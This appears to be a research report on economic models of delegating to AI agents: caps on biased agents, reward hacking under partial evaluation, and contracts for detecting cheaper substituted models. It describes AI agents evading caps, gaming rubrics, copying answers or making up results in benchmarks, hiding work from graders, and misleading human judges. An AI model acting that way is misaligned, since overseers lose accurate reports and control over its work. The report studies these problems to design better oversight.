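The cap reduces the harm from both average bias and uncertainty about bias, but it reduces the harm from uncertainty more. A cap of 0.53 cuts the harm from a small increase in variance by 94 per cent and the harm from a small increase in average bias by 67 per cent. The firm therefore accepts more variance in exchange for less average bias.

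The methods on this scale have no explicit cost. This matters because, for a firm with a cap, moving from 0.53 to 0.82 saves less than 0.003, so even a slight increase in training costs would outweigh the saving.

### Quadratic loss

The complementarity depends on how fast losses grow with the size of the error. By a calculation made for this report, if the firm's loss equaled the size of the error, |x − θ|, the best single cap would be 1 − b̄ and the minimum loss would be b̄ − b̄² − σ²/2. More uncertainty about the bias would then always lower the loss without changing the cap. The cross-partial would be zero, so the investments would be neither substitutes nor complements.

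When losses rise more steeply with the size of the error, the average bias must be larger before uncertainty about the bias helps the principal. Under quadratic loss, a little uncertainty helps once the average bias exceeds 1/3. If losses grow with the fourth power of the error, that threshold rises to 3/7. The case in which a better understanding of the bias hurts the principal is therefore least relevant to agents whose rare large errors would be disastrous.

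The proof that one cap is enough also needs losses that grow fast enough. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, studies the same uniform state and unknown upward bias with other loss functions. Quadratic loss grows fast enough for a single cap to be best, but the absolute error doesn't. Suppose the bias is 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability, so that the best single cap is 0.7. (Tanner gives the lower bias as 0.1, but the figures fit 0.2.) The principal can do better by offering two options:

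- anything up to 0.7, except between 0.4 and 0.6
- anything from 0.4 to 0.69

The gap deters the more biased agent, which accepts the slightly lower limit in return for a free choice below it. The less biased agent chooses the first option because it also wants to place orders below 0.4. In the example, this screening lowers the loss by only about 0.2 per cent.

### The distribution of states and biases

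A firm entering a new market may not know which order sizes it will need. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, drop the uniform distribution and minimise the loss in the worst possible state. A fixed cap then does not reduce that loss if the bias b is at most 0.5. Unless the cap removes all discretion, the agent still orders its preferred amount in some state, and the loss there is b².

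Their best rule always permits one low default order, forbids a range just above it, and then permits a range whose limits the firm draws at random. If the firm knows only that the bias is at most 0.3, this rule guarantees a loss of no more than about 0.081, compared with 0.09 under any fixed set of permitted orders. The rule depends only on the largest possible bias, not on b̄ or σ², so learning more about the agent is worth paying for only if it rules out the largest biases.

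The assumption that uncertainty is symmetric matters less. If the shape of the distribution stays fixed as b̄ and σ change, the cross-partial is the same for a lopsided distribution as for a symmetric one, but the threshold of 2b̄ changes. When large biases are rare and small ones common, understanding starts to hurt at a lower average bias, because the cap limits the rare large biases.

Bias in only one direction is a stronger assumption. Suppose an agent is equally likely to order 0.2 too much or 0.2 too little. Its average bias is zero, but it is not well aligned. The firm can permit only orders between 0.2 and 0.8, so that the cap restrains an agent that orders too much and the floor restrains one that orders too little. The loss is then 0.0293 with either kind of agent, the same as if the firm knew the direction of the bias. Learning the direction therefore does not reduce the loss,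 even though σ² is 0.04.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the state. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (*Prior-Free Delegation*, 2026) consider an agent that overreacts, ordering too little when needs are small and too much when they are large. They find that a principal who wants to limit the worst-case loss should let this agent choose freely near the point where the two agree and restrain it further away. If the agent underreacts, the principal should randomise even where the two agree, to make bolder choices more attractive by comparison.

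Some misaligned agents might want the opposite of what the principal wants, rather than a bit more of it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models an AI adviser that is either fully aligned or fully hostile and recommends which patients to treat. The designer limits what the AI knows about the patients. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment, and the AI can only distinguish one particular 1 per cent of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1 per cent to be treated wrongly. When past data already show that each group of patients has either a low or a high need for treatment, giving the AI more information improves the best case and worsens the worst case at a constant rate. A designer who weighs the two cases in fixed proportions should then trust the AI completely or not at all. In the ordering example, by contrast, the best cap tightens gradually as the agent gets worse.

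### Knowledge, evasion and other forms of control

The ordering agent learns θ at no cost. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, study an agent that has to pay for its information, and find conditions under which the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. Under those conditions, alignment investment that removed the slight bias would make the principal worse off.

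The model also assumes that the agent can't evade the cap. If the agent in the first example evaded it on a random tenth of orders, the best cap would be the same, the loss would rise only from 0.0332 to 0.0349, and the cross-partial would shrink by a tenth. Evasion matters much more if it is the most biased agents who evade. If an agent with a bias of 0.3 always evaded the cap and one with a bias of 0.1 never did, the average loss would be 0.049, almost as high as with no cap.

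The same problem can make uncertainty about bias increase the loss instead of reducing it. Suppose an agent with a bias of 0.5 can evade the cap and less biased agents can't. An agent whose bias may be 0.3 or 0.5 then causes an average loss of 0.152, about twice the 0.0747 from an agent with a known bias of 0.4. A purchasing agent could evade a limit on single orders by splitting a large order into several small ones, so the firm would have to cap total spending as well.

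A cap may not be the only way to control the agent. If the developer can add a penalty of 2b̄ per unit ordered to the agent's reward, the agent orders θ + b − b̄, so its average bias disappears and the loss is σ², even with no cap. In the first example, this reduces the loss from 0.0332 to 0.01. Removing a unit of variance then reduces the loss by the same amount however biased the agent was initially, so alignment and understanding are no longer complements. Bergemann and colleagues show that a more elaborate set of rewards can remove the loss entirely, even if a biased monitor chooses among them, as long as the monitor can detect the agent's bias and the principal knows a limit on the monitor's own bias. Such rewards are mostly available to developers during training. A firm that buys a finished agent usually controls only the agent's permissions, so the results for a cap are more relevant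 to the firm.

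## A model of partial evaluation: effort moves to what is measured

The ordering agent can fail only by ordering the wrong amount. Most delegated work has several qualities, and a score usually covers only some of them. A research report should be complete, accurate, concise and well sourced, but a checklist of facts to include mainly rewards completeness.

Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests didn't measure. In the model, an agent divides effort among tasks, and the principal can pay a bonus only on measured results. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, the bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task, so the best bonus is smaller than for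 a single task and can be zero. A homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not care should pay a fixed price if care is essential. This holds only if the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner prefers.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this model to AI agents. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting gaps in the evaluation instead of doing what the principal wanted. Wang and Huang argue that it results from scoring fewer qualities than the principal cares about, so developers can't fix it as they would a bug.

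### The axioms and the agent's aims

Wang and Huang choose axioms that they think no alignment researcher would deny. The fifth applies only to agents with tools.

- The quality of the work has N dimensions, and N is at least 2.
- The evaluation covers K of them, and K is less than N.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort, B.
- With T tools, N is at least T + αT(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact.

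The model's results depend mostly on a further assumption about the agent's aims. The principal values a unit of quality on dimension i at w_i, and the score rewards it at r_i, which is always positive. The agent behaves as if it valued a covered dimension at λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i and an uncovered one at (1 − λ)w_i, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to its score and 1 − λ is the weight it gives to the principal's aims. Effort on a dimension improves only that dimension, with diminishing returns.

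Lowering λ corresponds to alignment investment, a, and covering more dimensions corresponds to monitoring investment, m. The second match is loose because the same checks may also supply the reward that trains the agent. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, which requires measuring the qualities the evaluation doesn't cover at least once.

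### Why uncovered dimensions get too little effort

The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight on each dimension to the principal's. This ratio is 1 − λ on every uncovered dimension and higher on every covered one. If it were the same on every dimension, the agent would divide its effort as the principal wished, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the best division.

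Every uncovered dimension gets less effort than the principal would like. Suppose instead that one of them got at least as much. At the agent's best division, the last unit of effort is worth the same to it on every dimension. Since the covered dimensions have higher ratios, the agent would have to give each of them more than the principal would like, and the other uncovered dimensions at least as much. The total would then exceed B, which is impossible. Total quality also falls short, because only one division of effort is best for the principal and the agent chooses a different one.

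The argument assumes that the agent puts some effort into every dimension. If the first bit of effort on a dimension isn't valuable enough, the agent may put none into it.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang call the ratio of the agent's weight to the principal's the distortion index, D. In an example made up for this report, a research agent has 100 units of effort to divide among four dimensions of quality. Quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. All four dimensions have a true weight of 1, so the principal wants 25 units spent on each. The agent's λ is 0.5.

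| Quality | Reward | D | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3 | 2 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Conciseness | none | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Sourcing | none | 0.5 | 4.4 |

With square-root production, effort is proportional to the square of the agent's weight. Total quality is 17.2 instead of 20, a loss of 14 per cent.

The agent here puts too much effort into a covered dimension exactly when its D exceeds the root mean square of the four indices, about 1.19. Wang and Huang wrongly put the cut-off at 1, the point above which the score rewards a dimension more than its true weight. Accuracy has a D of 1.1 but gets less than 25 units of effort, because completeness attracts so much. The cut-off can also be below 1. If the score rewarded completeness and accuracy at exactly their true weights, each would have a D of 1 but get 40 units, because the effort withdrawn from conciseness and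 sourcing would move to them.

The index is still useful for ranking. In the example, a dimension with a higher D gets more effort relative to the ideal. Developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality and can ask experts for the true weights, so they could rank the qualities before deployment, though only those that somebody has thought of. Wang and Huang use the index to explain flattery, which appears when human raters reward pleasing answers more than the principal values them.

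Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experimental test in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions. A second model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, and about 9 per cent to checks for errors and unwanted content.

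Three frontier models then compared medical answers from before and after training with the better of two graders. When they judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78 per cent. Their ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
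| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Wang and Huang predict this pattern, but the mechanism may be different. In their model, conciseness suffers because the agent puts its effort elsewhere. In the experiment, the answers became much longer, and extra material makes an answer less concise however much effort the agent has left. Wang and Huang exclude this effect by assuming that effort on one dimension never harms another. Mahmoud and colleagues also call their evidence about the cause correlational, and they ran training only once per configuration.

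The accuracy of checking mattered as well as its coverage. With a weaker grader and the same kind of rubric, overall quality fell about twice as far in medicine and five times as far in science. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal but examines a different step, in which separate verdicts are combined into one weighted sum.

### Falling coverage as tools are added

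Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, because the agent may use it well or badly. Each pair of tools that work together adds another, because the agent may pass the wrong output from one to the other. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If each check costs at least some fixed amount and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that square, the share of dimensions the evaluation covers, K/N, falls towards zero. Wang and Huang think budgets normally grow more slowly, because connecting each new tool costs about the same, while testing it with all the earlier tools becomes more expensive as their number grows.

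Suppose a fifth of all pairs of tools interact and a firm pays for two checks per tool. Ten tools create 19 dimensions, and the firm can cover them all. Fifty tools create 295, and the firm covers 34 per cent of them. A hundred tools create 1,090, and it covers 18 per cent.

Counting dimensions gives each one equal weight. If the agent rarely combines most of its tools, the uncovered pairs may matter little, and the covered share of the value may fall much more slowly than K/N.

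A firm could also test the final result, which reflects all the interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so K is 1 however sophisticated the evaluator is. This reply fails because the principal's own objective, the weighted sum of all the qualities, is also a single number, and an agent rewarded with that number would neglect none of them. The agent's effort depends on how strongly each quality affects the score, and it is hard to build an end-to-end test that responds to every quality.

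Wang and Huang propose an experiment that gives the same model more tools and measures the qualities that aren't scored. Apparently nobody has run it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a model with and without tools, but doesn't vary the number of tools.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer by keeping the tools fixed and lengthening the job. Thirteen models worked through chains of up to seven tasks in which they could take shortcuts, such as copying answers from a metadata file or making up results. Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two tasks, increased sharply at five, and then levelled off. Thaman points out that the fifth task is the first one graded by criteria the agent can't check for itself. The jump may therefore be due more to these criteria than to the number of interactions, and the levelling off doesn't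 suggest that shortcuts increase steadily with complexity.

All thirteen models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available. The cheating rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also finds more hacking on harder tasks in most of the models it tests. These results concern active cheating, whereas Wang and Huang's model is about neglect. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining the two into one rate.

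Thaman's results also give some reason to doubt that evaluation costs must grow so fast. Thaman cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent by protecting the grader, restricting file access and checking steps explicitly, with no significant loss of task success. However, Thaman expects diminishing returns from such measures as models find subtler exploits.

### Does distortion always grow with the uncovered share?

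Wang and Huang conclude that an agent with enough tools will be more distorted than one with any given level of coverage. They rely on their earlier result, which shows only that incomplete coverage causes some distortion and doesn't compare levels of coverage.

A calculation made for this report gives the relative loss for the case of square-root production and equal true weights. Let u = 1 − K/N be the uncovered share. The quality the agent achieves, as a share of the best possible, is the mean of its weights divided by their root mean square. The relative loss is 1 minus this share.

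If the score rewards each covered dimension at its true weight, the agent's weights are 1 on covered dimensions and 1 − λ on uncovered ones, and the relative loss is

1 − (1 − uλ)/√(1 − u + u(1 − λ)²)

If instead the total reward stays fixed and is shared among fewer dimensions as coverage falls, each covered dimension has a reward of 1/(1 − u), and the relative loss is

1 − 1/√(1 + λ²u/(1 − u))

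The table gives both losses in per cent.

| Uncovered share | λ = 0.5, true weights | λ = 0.5, fixed total | λ = 0.8, true weights | λ = 0.8, fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 10.6 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 44.5 | 24.1 | 61.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 80.3 | 6.6 | 87.5 |

With true weights, the loss rises until u reaches 1/(2 − λ), which is two thirds for λ = 0.5, and then falls back to zero as u approaches 1. It falls because, when almost every dimension is uncovered, the agent gives almost all of them the same weight, 1 − λ, and so divides its effort nearly as the principal would. With a fixed total, the reward is concentrated on fewer and fewer dimensions as u rises, and the loss approaches 100 per cent.

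Distortion therefore does not always grow with the uncovered share. Whether adding tools increases it depends on what happens to the rewards, which the axioms don't specify. A fixed total reward seems closer to practice, at least for rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues divide the score by the total weight of the criteria, so deleting half of that weight would double the influence of each remaining criterion.

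The fall back to zero also shows that the model leaves out how scores shape the agent in training. In the model, total effort is fixed and the agent already gives some weight to the principal's aims, so a partial score can only misdirect it. Without any score, the agent would divide its effort perfectly, like the builder on a fixed price. But real AI agents acquire much of their skill, and probably many of their aims, through training on scores, so a developer who stopped scoring would not be left with the same agent.

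If the agent cares only about its score, λ is 1 and both formulas become 1 − √(1 − u), which rises with u throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study such an agent in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They prove that if its optimisation converges, it drives every attribute missing from its reward to the lowest possible level. In their example, a recommendation system is rewarded for advertising revenue and engagement but not for diversity or community well-being. The principal gains at first, then loses more than it gained. They also give conditions under which the principal ends up arbitrarily worse off, and show that updating the reward at intervals can avoid this.

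### Are wider evaluation and better aims complements?

Wang and Huang say that widening evaluation and lowering λ are complements, which would agree with the delegation result on alignment and understanding. They state without proof that ∂²L/∂u∂λ > 0, where L is the loss. By the usual definition, this makes the two investments substitutes, because widening evaluation reduces u, and lowering λ prevents less loss when u is smaller.

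Their explanation also describes internalised aims and coverage first as substitutes and then as complements, and they can't be both at the same point. They first say that better internalised aims are worth most when little is covered, since those aims are then the agent's only reason to work on most dimensions. They then say that wider coverage is worth most when the agent has already internalised the principal's aims. The second claim also fails in the extreme case, because an agent with λ = 0 causes no loss and wider coverage can't improve on that.

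With a fixed total reward, the investments are substitutes when λ²u/(1 − u) is below 2 and complements when it is above 2. Since λ is less than 1, they can be complements only if more than two thirds of the dimensions are uncovered.

The table above contains an example of each. Start with u = 0.5 and λ = 0.8:

- Cutting u to 0.1 saves 18.5 percentage points of quality.
- Cutting λ to 0.5 saves 11.3.
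- Doing both saves 20.5, much less than the sum of 29.8, so the two are substitutes.

If u starts at 0.99 and the principal can cut it only to 0.9, the separate savings are 26.0 and 7.2 points, while both investments together save 43.0, so they are complements. When a principal starts with very little coverage, each investment may therefore make the other more worthwhile, until one of them has gone far enough to reverse this effect.

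With rewards at true weights, the sign also changes from positive to negative as u rises, but only after the loss has peaked. Beyond that peak, covering more dimensions increases the loss. The two investments are therefore substitutes in this case wherever wider coverage reduces the loss.

Wang and Huang advise planning training and evaluation together. This is sensible whether the two are complements or substitutes, because the best amount of one depends on the amount of the other. If they are substitutes, an improvement in the agent's aims is a reason to do less evaluation.

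Experiments have not yet measured this interaction. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models and better rewards are "complementary", and that larger models make better use of an improved reward. Even the best combination left a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent. But model size measures capability, and is a poor indicator of how far a model has internalised anyone's aims.

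### A conjectured capability threshold

So far the agent has taken its evaluation as given, which Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would also spend effort making its work harder to evaluate, for example by producing output too complicated for the grader to follow. They call this the Campbell regime. The names refer to the economist Charles Goodhart and the social scientist Donald Campbell, who both described how measures fail once people act on them.

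Wang and Huang treat the effort budget, B, as the agent's capability. An agent with little effort to spend gains more by working on its tasks. As B grows, further work brings diminishing returns, until B reaches a threshold where the agent gains more by hiding work. Wang and Huang present this as a conjecture because they haven't shown that this switch happens only once. They also conjecture that the principal may become worse off as the agent's capability rises past the threshold.

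Whether the agent gains from hiding its work also depends on how the rewards are set. If each covered dimension carries its own reward, hiding one forfeits that reward, so the agent never does it. If the total reward is fixed, hiding a dimension raises the reward on the remaining covered dimensions.

The square-root case with a fixed total reward has an exact threshold. In this example, also made up for this report, λ is 0.5 and half of the dimensions are uncovered at first. Spending x units of effort on hiding raises the ratio of uncovered to covered dimensions from 1 to 1 + 0.04x. The agent hides nothing until its total effort, B, exceeds 125 units, and then spends half of any further effort on hiding. An agent with 225 units therefore spends 50 on hiding, which raises the uncovered share to 75 per cent. The principal gets the same quality as from an agent with 125 units, so it gains nothing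 from the extra capability. If each unit of hiding raised the ratio by more than the previous one, extra capability beyond the threshold would make the principal worse off, in line with the second conjecture.

Capability can also hurt the principal even when the agent hides nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a different model, that a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect reward causes catastrophe unless the reward is specified in enormous detail. With the same reward, an agent with limited capability can improve on the status quo.

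Some of the evidence fits a weaker assumption that Wang and Huang also make, that more capable agents are harder to evaluate even if they don't try to avoid evaluation. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning. This doesn't show that any model spends effort on avoiding evaluation.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported more direct evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the training set-up. The original study trained models on rewards designed to resemble human approval, then asked people to judge the results within three minutes for reading questions and ten for programs. On the programs, the judges' error rate rose from 31 per cent before training to 46 per cent after it, and the trained model's programs were less readable. In *Is the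 evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In a version posted on LessWrong, they add that they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead. Wen and colleagues also used models of only one size, so their experiments could not have located a threshold even without the bugs.

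Studies that do compare models of different capability measure ordinary gaming, and their results disagree. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the hacking rate after training rose with model size, from 8 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 48 per cent at 7 billion and 65 per cent at 14 billion. *SpecBench* (2026) finds the opposite trend in coding agents. Both weak and strong models pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden test results is smaller for strong models, though it never disappears. *EvilGenie* (2025) finds no significant overall trend over time and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. A more capable model may be better at finding loopholes, but it also needs them less when it can do the task properly.

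## Contract models: when to inspect and how many agents to run

A customer who buys work from an AI service usually can't see which model produced it, so the supplier can save money by secretly switching to a cheaper model or by cutting a good model's reasoning short. Paying by results discourages this, but measuring results also costs money, so researchers have studied how a customer should divide spending between inspecting the work and rewarding it. In their contract models, the supplier hides how much computing it uses, but a developer can hide its spending on alignment in much the same way.

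An early answer was to inspect only after bad news. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a borrower who knows how much a project earned and an investor who has to pay for an audit to find out. Economists call this *costly state verification*. Without an audit, the borrower pays as little as the contract allows, so the contract has to set a fixed payment. The borrower asks for an audit only if it lowers the payment, and the best contract allows this only when the project has done badly. This contract resembles ordinary debt, with bankruptcy as the audit. The borrower can't affect how well the project does, but an AI supplier can, by choosing the model.

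### A cheap check before a costly one

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* also models the supplier's choice. The customer gets a free but crude signal, such as the length of an answer, and decides whether to pay for a closer inspection. The contract states in advance which signals lead to an inspection and what the supplier earns in each case.

Let R_i be the average value of model i's work to the customer and c_i its cost to the supplier. If the supplier uses model i, the customer makes an average payment of T_i and spends D_i on inspection, which leaves a gain of R_i − T_i − D_i. For each model, the customer looks for the contract that minimises T_i + D_i under these conditions:

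- T_i − c_i ≥ T_h − c_h for every other model h, so that the supplier does best with model i.
- No payment is negative.
- Each signal leads to an inspection either always or never.

The averages are

T_i = Σ_k P_i(k)·[(1 − x_k)·s_k + x_k·Σ_j P_i(j|k)·t_kj]

D_i = Σ_k P_i(k)·x_k·d_k

where P_i(k) is the chance of signal k under model i, and x_k is 1 if the customer inspects after signal k and 0 otherwise. The payment is s_k without an inspection and t_kj after an inspection with result j, and the inspection costs d_k. Having done this for every model, the customer picks the one with the largest gain.

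For a given inspection rule, finding the best payments is a routine linear program. But each extra signal doubles the number of possible rules, and in general even getting close to the best contract is NP-hard. The problem is manageable if the supplier has only a few models to choose from, or if the customer wants the most expensive model and the inspection result is independent of the first signal once the model is known.

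In a numerical example from *Adaptive Contracts*, an inspection costs 1, and the supplier can do the job properly or take either of two free shortcuts. The labels "properly" and "shortcuts" are this report's.

| Way of working | Cost to supplier | Passes quick check | Passes inspection | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut A | 0 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Shortcut B | 0 | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Proper work | 1 | 60% | 60% | 36% |

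The quick check can't expose shortcut B, which passes it as often as proper work does. The best contract inspects only the jobs that pass the quick check, and pays only if they pass the inspection too. Proper work is 6 percentage points more likely than shortcut A to pass both, so the payment t must satisfy 0.06t = 1, or about 16.7. The average payment is then 0.36 × 16.7 = 6. Inspections add 0.6 on average, bringing the total cost to 6.6, compared with 7 if the customer inspected every job.

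Only 1 of that 6.6 covers the cost of the work. The supplier keeps 5 as information rent because shortcut A passes both checks almost as often as proper work. The remaining 0.6 is the cost of monitoring, which brings the agency cost to 5.6.

Inspection can also use up the whole benefit of delegation. Suppose a good model costs the supplier 1 and produces work worth 2, and the customer must pay 1 for an inspection to tell whether the supplier used it. The customer then spends 2 to get work worth 2. If the customer could trust the supplier, the two would have a surplus of 1 to share.

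### Inspecting at random

Townsend found that random audits can beat fixed ones, and they do here too. Suppose the customer inspects 62.5 per cent of the jobs that pass the quick check, and pays about 13.3 for every job that passes the check unless it fails an inspection. The average payment is still 6, but inspections now cost 0.375, so the total falls to 6.375. If the customer inspected fewer jobs but kept the same payment, the supplier would prefer shortcut B.

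A customer who can promise any payment can do better still. Inspecting one in a hundred of these jobs, and paying 1,667 only when an inspected job passes, costs 6.006 on average. Halving the inspection rate and doubling the payment always saves a little more, so there is no best contract. Becker's rare but heavy fines follow the same logic, and Townsend's audits can likewise become almost free if penalties have no limit. But under the 1,667 contract, a supplier who did proper work every time would be paid for only about one job in 280.

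*Adaptive Contracts* treats such schemes as impractical and considers two restrictions that rule them out. Under the first, an inspection can never raise the payment, which gives the total of 6.375 above. Under the second, the customer can't commit to an inspection rate. The supplier will then believe that the customer inspects at random only if the customer expects to save exactly as much through failed inspections as the inspections cost. In the example, this gives an inspection rate of 52.5 per cent and a total of 6.315.

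### Savings on benchmark data

The paper also calculates the best contracts for two benchmark datasets. No supplier worked under these contracts, so the results show what the customer would save if suppliers responded as the model assumes.

The AlpacaEval data cover 805 general questions and three older OpenAI models. The cheap signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. In an inspection, which costs $0.30, people compare the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The calculation assumes that a winning answer is worth $2. The best contract pays 3 cents for any long answer without inspecting it. It inspects short answers and pays 47 cents for those that win. The customer gains $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt. The size of that advantage is uncertain. Adapting helps in about 90 per cent of resamples of the questions, and in those the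 advantage ranges from 1.5 to 21 per cent.

On average the customer pays about 5 cents per answer and spends 3.3 cents on inspection. Running GPT-4o, the best of the three models, costs the supplier less than half a cent, so most of the payment is rent. The customer is still better off than it would be without inspection, when its best choice would be GPT-4o Mini. Inspection benefits both sides when, as here, it makes a better model worth paying for. If inspection cheaply reveals which model did the work, it removes the supplier's rent instead.

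The AlpacaEval contract is also easy to game. By a rough calculation from these figures, a supplier would earn more by keeping every answer under 250 characters, if at least 11 per cent of them still won. Each answer would cost the customer 30 cents to inspect. *Adaptive Contracts* acknowledges that suppliers can manipulate length, and suggests measures that are harder to fake, such as software tests.

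The other data set, SWE-bench, consists of software bugs for models to fix. The customer wants GPT-5, which fixes 65 per cent of them at a cost of 140. The supplier's main temptation is to use GPT-5 mini, which fixes 60 per cent at a cost of 18. The customer checks two fixes and may then check eight more. As checks get more expensive, the best policy changes from checking the further eight after two successes to checking them after two failures, and finally to not checking them at all. The table, calculated for this report from the same success rates and costs, leaves out the cost of the first two checks.

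| Cost per check | When to inspect | Average payment | Inspection | Total | Supplier's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | After two successes | 217 | 169 | 386 | 76 |
| 125 | After two failures | 379 | 123 | 502 | 239 |
| 500 | Never | 797 | 0 | 797 | 657 |

Inspecting after two failures saves money because GPT-5 rarely fails twice in a row. But the resulting contract pays only if the first two fixes fail and the next eight all succeed, which happens about once in 256 batches. The payment is then about 97,000, nearly 700 times what GPT-5 costs to run. *Adaptive Contracts* rejects such rare, enormous payments as impractical when inspection is random. The saving at a cost of 125 therefore depends on a supplier that doesn't mind risk at all and can't deliberately fail the first two checks.

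### When the supplier also chooses how hard to work

A supplier can run the promised model and still skimp on tokens. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the supplier secretly chooses both the model and the token budget. The customer measures the quality of each answer at no cost and pays the supplier a share s of its value. This contract is linear because the payment is proportional to quality.

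With x tokens, a model's quality is Q(1 − e^(−kx)), where Q is the best it can do and k is how fast it gets there. If a token costs c, the supplier maximises s·Q(1 − e^(−kx)) − c·x. It does no work unless s exceeds τ = c/(Q·k), and above that it uses ln(s/τ)/k tokens. Quality is then Q(1 − τ/s), so the customer keeps

(1 − s)·Q·(1 − τ/s)

The customer keeps the most after paying the supplier when it offers a share s = √τ. If τ is 0.04, for example, that share is 0.2, and the customer gets 80 per cent of the best possible quality and keeps 64 per cent of Q.

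A choice of models complicates this, because the supplier switches to the better one only above a threshold share. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curve to two sizes of Llama 3.2, an open-weight language model, on maths problems. At the prices they set, their formulas imply that the customer would offer a share of 0.23 for the larger model if it could see which one the supplier used. But the supplier prefers the smaller model at that share and switches only at about 0.37. The customer does best by offering 0.37, which leaves it with the equivalent of 44.6 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 49.0 if it could see the model and 37.2 if it settled for the smaller one.

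If measuring quality costs the same for every answer, the cost doesn't change the best share. It matters only if it exceeds what the customer would keep, in which case the customer shouldn't offer a contract.

Sreenivas and Larson then trained bandit learners, simple algorithms that find good options by trial and error, to play the supplier. Each learner chose which language model to run and how many tokens to give it. After 2,000 rounds of 16 questions, the learner with the two Llama models switched at a share of 0.41, against a predicted 0.37. Most other pairs also came within about 15 per cent of the prediction, and a learner in the customer's role settled close to the predicted share. The test was fairly easy, because the supplier's learner received inputs already in the form of the theoretical solution. A simpler learner showed similar trends but took longer.

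Language models did worse in the same role. Sreenivas and Larson prompted three larger ones to choose the model and the budget, and showed each one the results of its last 20 rounds. All three moved to the better model as the share rose, but less sharply than the theory predicts, and all three bought too few tokens.

### Customers who can leave at any time

Most AI services let the customer cancel at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows how this can ruin an otherwise good contract. Suppose a customer pays for each success but leaves after the first one, perhaps because they only want a single theorem proved. The supplier gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it picks the model that costs less per success. In the paper's benchmark data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds on 61 per cent of coding tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50 per cent, but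 Opus costs more than three times as much, so the supplier would run Sonnet. A contract that pays only for an unbroken run of successes fails when the customer leaves after the first failure, because the supplier then never gets paid.

The proposed contract pays a fixed sum if the record, whenever it ends, is at least as likely under the promised model as under the cheap one. With these two models, the supplier earns the sum if about 56 per cent or more of the tasks succeeded. This contract has the smallest maximum payment of any that keeps the supplier honest no matter how the customer decides when to leave. An honest supplier can still lose its pay through bad luck. The customer can make this less likely by loosening the test, but then has to offer a larger sum.

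### How many agents to run

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a principal who chooses the number of agents (n), their bonus (b), and whether to hire a supervisor.

The principal sees only a noisy measure of the team's total output. The variance of the error is σ²·G(n), where G grows faster than n, so larger teams are disproportionately hard to measure. Each agent earns a salary plus b per unit of measured output, and a unit is worth v to the principal. Effort e costs an agent c·e²/2, so it works until e = b/c. Agents also dislike variable pay, to a degree r, and the principal has to compensate them for it. For a team of a given size, the best bonus is

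b = v/(1 + r·c·σ²·G(n))

and the best size satisfies

n·G′(n) − G(n) = 1/(r·c·σ²)

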